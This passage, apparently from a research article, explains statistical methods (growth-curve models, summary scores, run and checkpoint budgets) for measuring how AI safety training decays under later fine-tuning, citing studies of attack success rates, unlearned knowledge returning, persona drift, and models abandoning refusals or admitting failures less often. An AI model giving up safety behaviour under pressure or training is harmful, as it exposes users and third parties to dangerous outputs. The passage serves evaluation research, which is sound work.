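Gemma and Haiku abandoned a refusal equally often. Haiku's PFR is higher because it refused less often at first, so the same number of failures is a larger share of its refusals. But the product can't replace the PFR. Mistral has the lowest product of the three only because it had few refusals to abandon.

These figures need some caution because the paper's tables conflict. For four models, the share of conversations with a refusal followed by a failure is higher than the share with any failure (4% compared with 2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example).

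Even accurate PFRs are hard to compare between models, because the models refuse different requests. For example, two models might each receive 40 blatant requests and 40 subtle ones. Model X refuses only the blatant ones and later complies with 4 of them, so its PFR is 10%. Model Y refuses all 80 and later complies with 4 of the blatant ones and 16 of the subtle ones, so its PFR is 25%. Y looks less persistent, although it did as well as X on the blatant requests and kept refusing 24 subtle ones that X never refused.

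In *BLINDSPOT*, models that refused less often at first generally had higher PFRs. If those models refused mostly blatant requests, this selection would have lowered their PFRs, so it is unlikely to explain the pattern. Comparing two models only on requests that both refused at first would be fairer, but still imperfect, because the simulated user responds to each model's answers and the conversations soon diverge.

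Studies of unlearning can have the same problem. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) calculates its recovery rate only over the questions that a method unlearned. A method that removes 10 facts out of 100 and lets 1 return has a recovery rate of 10%. One that removes 80 and lets 20 return has a higher rate, 25%, even though it leaves 60 facts missing and the first method leaves only 9. Guessing can also inflate the recovery rate on multiple-choice tests. If a model guesses among four options, and researchers retest only the questions it got wrong, it will get about 25% of them right even if no knowledge has returned.

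What researchers should report beside each score depends on what the score leaves out:

| Score | What makes it look better | Separates the start from the decline? | Minimum to report beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper resistance integral | A safer start, a slower decline, higher capability, or ignorance of the hazardous subject | No | Safety and capability at every checkpoint, for the treated model and an untreated control |
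| Recovery area | Slower recovery, especially wherever checkpoints are dense if intervals have equal weight | Yes, but it discards the start | The initial effect with its margin of error, and the steps measured |
| Accuracy regained | Slower recovery, little unlearning to begin with, or a damaged model | No | Accuracy before and after unlearning, the control's accuracy, and general ability |
| Peak score | A safer start, a smaller decline, or fewer checkpoints | No | The starting score, the step of the peak, and the number of checkpoints |
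| Steps to a threshold | A safer start or a slower decline | No | The starting score, results for other thresholds, and the number and final scores of runs that never crossed |
| Half-life | A slower loss of the first half of the effect | Yes, if decay is exponential | The initial effect, the effect at the last checkpoint, and the number of runs that never lost half |
| Failure after an initial refusal | Firmer refusals, or refusing only blatant requests | Only if the models refuse the same requests | The initial refusal rate, failures as a share of all conversations, and results for requests that both models refused |

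## Growth-curve models for safety trajectories

A growth-curve model fits a curve to every training run and estimates separately how the intervention changed the starting levels and the rates of decline. A summary score instead reduces each trajectory to one number before researchers compare interventions.

Education researchers developed much of the method to study how children learn. Bryk and Raudenbush, writing in the *American Journal of Education*, complained that their colleagues rarely stated an explicit model of how an individual grows. *Individual Growth Modeling* (Singer and Willett, 2005) illustrates the method with a trial that resembles a safety study. Researchers randomly assigned 103 children from low-income families to an early-education programme or a control group. The control group's cognitive scores averaged 107.84 at age one and fell by 21.13 points a year. The programme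 group started 6.85 points higher and lost 5.27 fewer points a year. The model therefore gives two effects of the programme, one on the starting level and one on the slope.

### The two-level model

Level 1 describes a single training run. If p is the attack success rate of run i after t steps of later training,

ln(p/(1 − p)) = π₀ᵢ + π₁ᵢ · t

Here π₀ᵢ is the run's log-odds of a harmful answer at step 0, and π₁ᵢ is how much the log-odds rise per step. A straight line in log-odds never predicts a rate below 0% or above 100%.

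Level 2 describes how starting levels and slopes differ between runs:

π₀ᵢ = γ₀₀ + γ₀₁ · Sᵢ + ζ₀ᵢ

π₁ᵢ = γ₁₀ + γ₁₁ · Sᵢ + ζ₁ᵢ

Sᵢ is 1 if the run included the intervention and 0 if it was an untreated control. The terms ζ₀ᵢ and ζ₁ᵢ measure how much a run's starting value and slope differ from its group's averages.

Interventions A and B have one run each and two checkpoints, so they can be fitted by hand. A's attack success rate rises from 10% to 45% in 100 steps. Its log-odds rise from ln(10/90) = −2.20 to ln(45/55) = −0.20, a slope of 2.00/100, or about 0.020 per step. B's log-odds rise from −0.41 to −0.20, a slope of about 0.002. The control stays at 60%, so its log-odds stay at 0.41 and its slope is zero. Subtracting the control's starting log-odds and slope from those of A and B gives the effects of the two interventions.

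| Coefficient | Meaning | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ₀₀ | Control's log-odds at step 0 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| γ₀₁ | Effect of the intervention on the start | −2.60 | −0.81 |
| γ₁₀ | Control's change per step | 0 | 0 |
| γ₁₁ | Effect of the intervention on the slope | 0.020 | 0.002 |

The initial effect is negative here because the intervention reduces harmful answers. Without an intervention, the model gives 60 harmful answers for every 40 harmless ones, so the odds of a harmful answer are 1.5. Intervention A multiplies these odds by e^(−2.60), or 0.074. This lowers them to 0.11, which is about 10 harmful answers for every 90 harmless ones. Later training raises the odds under A by about 2% per step.

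If later training also changed the control, γ₁₀ would measure that change. For example, if the control's rate rose from 60% to 70% over the 100 steps, γ₁₀ would be 0.0044, and A's γ₁₁ would fall from 0.020 to about 0.016 because part of A's rise would no longer count as a loss of the intervention's effect.

With several runs, researchers could fit a line to each run and average the lines in each group. A growth-curve model improves on this by estimating the individual lines and the group averages together. It uses the number of harmful answers at each checkpoint, so it gives less weight to imprecise scores and can handle a checkpoint with no harmful answers, where the measured log-odds would be minus infinity. Runs can have different numbers of checkpoints, so a run that crashes halfway still contributes data.

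The model also corrects the slopes of individual runs for regression to the mean by pulling each one towards the group average. If the measured slopes have a reliability of 0.7 and an average of 0.020, a run with a measured slope of 0.030 gets an estimated slope of 0.027.

### Do runs that start safer decline faster?

The model also estimates how much starting levels and slopes vary between runs, and the covariance between them. When the outcome is the log-odds of a harmful answer, a negative covariance means that runs with safer starts tend to lose safety faster, and a positive one means that they tend to lose it more slowly. The interpretation depends on whether higher scores are better or worse. In *Trajectories of Child and Caregiver Positive Coping*, a study of family therapy, higher scores are better, and a negative covariance means that people who started with lower scores improved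 more.

Correlating each run's first score with its later change would be misleading because regression to the mean makes runs with safe first scores appear to decline faster. The growth-curve model avoids most of this bias by separating testing error from real variation between runs.

The covariance is hard to estimate, however. In Singer and Willett's example, which has 103 children with three tests each, the estimate is −36.41. Together with the two variances, this implies a correlation of −0.93, but neither the covariance nor the variance of the slopes was statistically distinguishable from zero. Estimates from a dozen training runs would usually be even less precise.

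Even a precise estimate of the covariance between starting level and slope would describe only differences between runs of the same intervention. It wouldn't show what would happen if developers made the intervention stronger, because whatever gave some runs a better start might also have affected their slopes. Researchers need to vary the intervention's strength to find that out.

Two models can also start at the same level and decline at different rates. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) took Qwen1.5 models of three sizes and trained half of them on 1,000 harmful answers. They then gave all the models the same safety training on 1,000 examples, which left both groups with attack success rates near zero. Finally, they trained all the models on harmful examples and compared how much each rate rose from its own starting point. At all three sizes, the models with a harmful history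 became unsafe faster at first. In growth-curve terms, γ₀₁ was about zero and γ₁₁ was positive. But rates near zero can hide real differences at the start, and each size had only three training runs.

### Where time zero belongs

The intercept is the log-odds at t = 0, whatever moment the researchers choose to call 0. It measures the initial effect only if t = 0 is the end of the intervention, before any later training. If they put time zero c steps later, the estimated effect on the intercept becomes

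γ₀₁ + c · γ₁₁

Suppose someone first tests A and B after 100 steps of later training and labels that test time zero. The effect on the intercept is then −0.61 for both, so their initial effects would appear equal, even though they actually started at −2.60 and −0.81. The slopes would not change.

Singer and Willett use a trial of antidepressants to show how much the choice of time zero can matter. The estimated effect on positive mood was −3.11 at the start of the week, 15.35 in the middle and 33.80 at the end. All three estimates come from the same fitted lines, but only the last is statistically significant. In the early-education trial, they think the programme group was ahead at age one probably because the programme had already begun. If the same straight lines applied from birth, the gap would have been 1.58 points at birth, compared with 6.85 at age one.

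The covariance between starting level and slope also depends on where time zero is set. Suppose that, across runs, log-odds at step 0 have a standard deviation of 0.4, slopes have a standard deviation of 0.004 per step, and the two are uncorrelated. By step 100, runs with steeper slopes will have risen further, so the correlation between level and slope will be 0.71. A study that sets time zero at step 100 would find a strong correlation that was absent at the end of the intervention.

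Researchers need to test every run at step 0. Estimating the step 0 score by extending a line back from step 10 would be risky, because most of the rise in harmful answers that Qi and colleagues saw when training on harmless data came in the first ten steps.

### Why the model needs an asymptote

The straight line for A fits both of its scores exactly but makes poor predictions soon after them. At step 200 it predicts log-odds of −2.20 + 200 × 0.020 = 1.80, an attack success rate of about 86%, while the untreated control is still at 60%. Later training might leave a treated model less safe than one that never had safety training, but A's scores give no evidence of this. The prediction comes entirely from assuming a straight line, which passes the control at about step 130 and keeps rising.

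One repair is a piecewise line, which changes slope at a chosen step called a knot. Suppose researchers also test A at step 300 and find a rate of 59%. With a knot at step 100, the slope is 0.020 before the knot and about 0.003 after. The piecewise line fits the data reasonably well but still has no upper limit, so it would pass the control at about step 315.

Another is an exponential curve that approaches the control without crossing it:

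L(t) = L_control(t) − D · e^(−kt)

L is the log-odds of a harmful answer, D is the size of the initial effect in log-odds, and k is the rate at which the effect fades. For A, D = 2.60 and k = 0.0146, which gives a half-life of 48 steps. For B, D = 0.81 and k = 0.0029, which gives a half-life of 238 steps. The earlier half-lives of 58 and 241 steps differ from these because they were calculated from the effect in percentage points.

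| Curve for A | Step 0 | Step 50 | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 10% | 23% | 45% | 86% | 98% |
| Piecewise line, knot at step 100 | 10% | 23% | 45% | 52% | 59% |
| Exponential approach to the control | 10% | 30% | 45% | 57% | 59% |

Adding a squared term to the straight line is a common alternative, but it works badly here. A quadratic curve through A's scores at steps 0, 100 and 300 would peak at 67% and then fall to 26% by step 400, as if more of the same training had restored safety.

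Singer and Willett use a curve with two limits to model how children learn a board game, because the rules allow a child between 1 and 20 moves before a fatal mistake. In a safety study, the upper limit is the untreated control's level, which is another reason to train a control. If part of the effect might be permanent, researchers can add a plateau below that level. They would need late checkpoints to estimate the plateau, because early on an effect that fades slowly looks much like one that partly persists.

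The exponential curve can't follow harmfulness that rises and then falls, but a piecewise line can. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, harmfulness either kept rising or stayed high after the first pass through the data, which is compatible with an asymptote. But Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harmfulness often fell again in later passes.

### A growth-curve study of persona drift

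Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, applied a growth-curve model to a different kind of decline in language models. They told four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, to play a student with ADHD who is telling a friend about the school day. In long conversations, the models gradually stopped showing the symptoms. The researchers ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. At seven checkpoints, one after every four turns, four judge models rated the symptoms in the latest segment on a scale from 0 to 54.

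A sixth of the conversations had no intervention, and their average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6. In the others, the researchers repeated the full description of the persona, inserted a short reminder of it, or had another model write specific instructions about the symptoms that had faded. They gave the first two either on a fixed schedule or whenever the score had moved far enough from its starting value (adaptive timing). They gave the specific instructions only with adaptive timing.

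The shape of the curve was chosen by comparing five options on only the conversations without an intervention. The comparison used the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which measures how badly a model fits and adds a penalty for each extra parameter, so lower is better. A piecewise line scored 8,706, a logarithmic curve 8,724, a quadratic 8,773 and a straight line 8,893. A model with a separate average for every checkpoint scored 8,711, so the piecewise line fitted about as well as possible while using fewer parameters. The knot, where the line's slope changes, was at checkpoint 2 because the interventions could not affect any score before checkpoint 3.

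Each conversation had its own starting level and slope. The table shows the average slopes after the knot.

| Condition | Change per checkpoint | Difference from no intervention (95% interval) | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | −2.39 | | |
| Short reminder, fixed schedule | −1.86 | 0.53 (0.27 to 0.79) | 22% |
| Short reminder, adaptive | −1.74 | 0.65 (0.39 to 0.91) | 27% |
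| Full description, fixed schedule | −1.56 | 0.83 (0.57 to 1.09) | 35% |
| Full description, adaptive | −1.47 | 0.92 (0.66 to 1.18) | 38% |
| Specific instructions, adaptive | −0.32 | 2.07 (1.81 to 2.33) | 87% |

Every intervention slowed the decline, but none stopped it. Adaptive timing had no clear overall advantage over a fixed schedule. The large effect of the specific instructions may partly reflect the scoring, since the researchers used the same 18 symptoms to write the instructions and to measure the result.

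The conditions were identical up to checkpoint 1, so any difference there had to come from chance. Leins and colleagues found no overall difference, although in one adjusted analysis, the adaptive full description scored slightly below the condition without an intervention. When they repeated the main analysis using each conversation's change from its first score, all five interventions still slowed the decline.

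The average slopes don't show that scores alternately rose and fell. With the full description on a fixed schedule, scores rose by an average of 0.82 points between checkpoints when the researchers had inserted a prompt and fell by an average of 5.19 when they hadn't, though the second figure includes the steep initial decline, which came before any prompts. The straight segment also can't continue for long, because at −2.39 points per checkpoint, the average score in conversations without an intervention would reach zero about three checkpoints after the study ended.

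Much of this also applies to models whose weights are changing. Researchers can use the same nested structure, choose the shape before comparing interventions, check the starting scores, and test differences in slope directly. But a conversation doesn't change the weights, so its decline ends when someone opens a new chat, and its slopes don't show how fast fine-tuning removes refusals. Conversations are also far easier to repeat than training runs. Even with 1,200 conversations, some versions of the growth model produced warnings that the data could not support all the variances and covariances. Leins and colleagues found that simplifying the growth model hardly changed their slope estimates, but a study with 20 training runs is likely to have more trouble.

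### Checkpoints are not replicates

Testing three runs at 20 checkpoints each gives 60 scores but only three independent observations of how a run turns out. The weights at step 100 are the weights at step 95 after five more updates, so a run that is unusually unsafe at one checkpoint will probably be unsafe at the next.

Treating the 60 scores as independent would make the results look much too precise. If the log-odds have a standard deviation of 0.4 between runs and a testing error of 0.2, the standard error of the average level would appear to be 0.06. It is actually 0.23, and testing more checkpoints would hardly reduce it.

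Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, show how much repeated runs of the same training can differ. They started with a small Qwen model that had learned to admit when its solution to an arithmetic puzzle had failed, then trained 20 copies of it for 300 steps each with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct solutions. The model admitted 67.7% of its failures before this training and 62.8% on average afterwards. This small average drop conceals large changes in both directions, as individual runs ended anywhere from 25.7% to 90.3%, with ten above the starting model and ten below. In log-odds, the slopes ranged from about −0.006 to +0.005 per step. All the runs started from the same model, so none of this variation came from differences in the starting point.

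A new seed is only one source of such differences. Feng and colleagues kept the seed fixed and changed how the computer split each batch, which alters only tiny rounding errors. The final rate still ranged from 18.6% to 84.8%. When they fixed that setting too, every run produced exactly the same model, so those runs are not replicates either.

They also restarted training ten times from the same state at step 150, changing only the randomness that followed. In the most variable of eight such tests, the final rates ranged from 11.2% to 88.0%. Researchers who apply an intervention once and repeat only the later training will capture this kind of variation, but they have to repeat both to capture the variation in the intervention itself.

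The order of the 20 runs was only weakly preserved during training, so a run that is ahead halfway may not be ahead at the end. This is a problem for any model that gives each run its own line. Researchers can allow for these changes in order by letting the errors at neighbouring checkpoints be correlated, but estimating that correlation takes many checkpoints.

### Prompts as a further level

Prompts differ too, and since every run answers the same ones, researchers can add terms for prompt j:

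ln(p/(1 − p)) = π₀ᵢ + π₁ᵢ · t + uⱼ + vⱼ · t

where uⱼ is higher for prompts that models answer more readily, and vⱼ is higher for prompts whose refusals disappear faster.

*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) includes a term like uⱼ because the models it tested answered the same prompts under several conditions. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) does the same for 174 facts. If participants write the prompts, the analysis may need a separate term for each participant. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) includes one, partly because participants write prompts differently.

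These terms change the meaning of the other coefficients, which now describe a typical prompt. Suppose the typical prompt has log-odds of −2.2, or a 10% chance of a harmful answer, and prompts vary around it with a standard deviation of 2. The average rate over all prompts is then about 20%, because the prompts most likely to get harmful answers raise it. To get the effect in percentage points, researchers should average the predicted rates over all prompts for the control and for the treated model, then take the difference.

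### Dividing a budget between runs and checkpoints

For a straight line, the variance of a group's average slope is

(T + V)/n

where n is the number of runs, T is the variance of the true slopes between runs, and V is the error variance of one run's measured slope. More checkpoints reduce only V, while more runs reduce the whole sum.

Raudenbush and Liu (2001), in *Effects of Study Duration, Frequency of Observation, and Sample Size on Power*, calculated how interview frequency and sample size would affect a study of teenagers' tolerance of antisocial behaviour. With 238 teenagers and five yearly interviews, the study would have a 61% chance of detecting an effect of the assumed size. Interviewing them six times a year, for 25 interviews each, would raise this to 79%. Increasing the sample to 400, with five interviews each, would raise it to 83%. In a second example, testing 22 children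 eight times would give a 54% chance of detecting a difference in how fast vocabulary growth speeds up. Testing 44 children four times would give a 79% chance with the same total of 176 tests.

For a similar calculation with training runs, suppose each run costs 10 units, testing a checkpoint costs 1, and researchers can spend 240 units on each group. True slopes have a standard deviation of 0.004 per step, each test has an error of 0.2 in log-odds, and the checkpoints are evenly spaced over 100 steps.

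| Checkpoints per run | Runs | Standard error of the average change over 100 steps (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 16 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 12 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 8 | 0.15 |

Two checkpoints give the most precise slope if the trajectory is a straight line, but they can't show whether it is. Going from two to five loses very little precision and reveals much more about the shape, so it is usually worth it. Going from ten to 20 would be harder to justify. Extra checkpoints are easier to justify when training each run takes more of the budget. If training a run took 100 units of a 1,200-unit budget, ten runs with 20 checkpoints each would give a slightly more precise slope than 11 runs with two.

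Raudenbush and Liu also found that spreading the same five interviews over eight years instead of four would raise the chance of detecting the effect from 61% to 80%. They warn that this assumes the straight line continues through the extra years. That is a poor assumption for A, whose curve has nearly flattened by step 200.

### A complete design

A study of two interventions like A and B could have seven groups: each intervention at three strengths, plus an untreated control. Six seeds per group would make 42 training runs. Each treated run repeats both the intervention and the later training, while each control run repeats only the later training. All 42 runs use the same data in the later training, in an order that depends on the seed.

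Before the first run, the researchers write down the unit of time, the curve shape they expect, and the training steps at which they will compare the groups. Steps are a good unit here because the learning rate and batch size can stay constant. A study that compares different datasets might use tokens or gain on the task instead. Stating the unit in advance prevents researchers from picking whichever favours their intervention.

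Checkpoints at steps 0, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100, 200 and 300 would cover the early period closely. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark for changes in a model's persona during long coding sessions, shows the value of this spacing. Its main tests included only two measurements in the model's first 1,338 steps, at steps 100 and 1,300. It then measured four Claude models at eight points from step 1 to step 1,500. Sonnet 4.5 had already drifted at step 1, and Haiku 4.5 crossed the threshold for drift by step 5. Sonnet 4.6 showed almost no drift at step 5 but a lot by step 25, and Opus 4.1 never crossed the threshold. The original measurements could not have distinguished the first three models' patterns.

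At every checkpoint, the same judge scores answers to the same 240 harmful prompts, and the researchers also count refusals of 240 harmless ones. The 336 checkpoint tests produce about 161,000 answers in total. A separate test of general ability would identify damaged models.

To analyse the effect of strength, researchers can add a variable Dᵢ to both level-2 equations. It is −1, 0 or 1 for the weak, medium and strong versions, and 0 for the control. For the slope,

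π₁ᵢ = γ₁₀ + γ₁₁ · Sᵢ + γ₁₂ · Dᵢ + ζ₁ᵢ

If γ₁₂ is positive, stronger versions lose safety faster in log-odds. In the exponential model, the researchers would instead let the fading rate k depend on Dᵢ to test whether stronger versions have shorter half-lives. Because the researchers set the strength themselves, the result from either model is better evidence about the effect of strengthening an intervention than the covariance between starting levels and slopes.

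### Objections

The design is expensive because it takes 42 runs. Most studies of fine-tuning use far fewer, and a developer can't train a very large model that many times. Low-rank training of small models makes the full design affordable, and its results can guide a smaller study of the large model, though small and large models may not decline in the same way. Researchers can also save money by keeping all the checkpoints, testing the first and last, and then testing the ones in between only for groups that have changed. If they have to cut part of the design, dropping the medium strength would do less harm than dropping the control or using only one seed.

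Another valid objection is that a handful of runs can't support a model with so many variances. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, the effect of one editing method was 0.047, 0.090 or 0.149 depending on the seed, which changed only the order of the same 1,000 edits. The paper treats the seeds as three particular cases because three are too few to estimate how much the effect varies across seeds in general. Three runs picked at random from Feng and colleagues' 20 would have had a 21% chance of all ending on the same side of the starting model, which would have looked like a consistent gain or loss.

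Combining seven groups of six runs gives 42 runs for estimating the variation between seeds, if that variation is about equally large in every group. With fewer runs, researchers can simplify the model by dropping first the covariance and then the variation in slopes, and can show every run's trajectory. *The Hitchhiker's guide to longitudinal models* notes that estimating a separate slope for each individual typically requires at least three time points, whereas an average slope can be estimated from individuals with fewer. A simpler model can still estimate the average loss, but its margins of error will be too narrow if slopes vary and it omits that variation.

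The curve might also have the wrong shape. Under the fourth-power law, for example, early scores would be nearly flat, and a straight line through them would predict hardly any loss. Comparing several shapes, as Leins and colleagues did, protects against this only within the range of the data. Researchers can also estimate the effect at each checkpoint separately, without assuming any curve. If these estimates disagree with the curve, they are more trustworthy. Neither method is a good basis for predictions far beyond the last checkpoint.

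Abrupt collapse is harder to deal with, because an average curve can look gradual even if no run declines gradually. Suppose five runs each jump from 10% to 60%, at steps 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Their average climbs steadily and is 30% at step 50, when two runs have collapsed and three haven't changed. A developer who relied on the average might wrongly expect an early warning before a run collapses.

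Plotting the runs separately would reveal the jumps. Researchers could then fit each run with an S-shaped curve that has its own midpoint, which models when the run collapses rather than how fast it declines, or they could analyse the crossing times with the Kaplan–Meier method. If the data change at a known step, such as the start of a second task, Singer and Willett add one term that lets the level jump there and another that lets the slope change. If the step is unknown, the gap between checkpoints limits how precisely researchers can date the collapse. A run that is safe at step 100 and unsafe at step 200 could have collapsed anywhere in between, so it helps to save more checkpoints than researchers plan to test and later test the ones in the gap.
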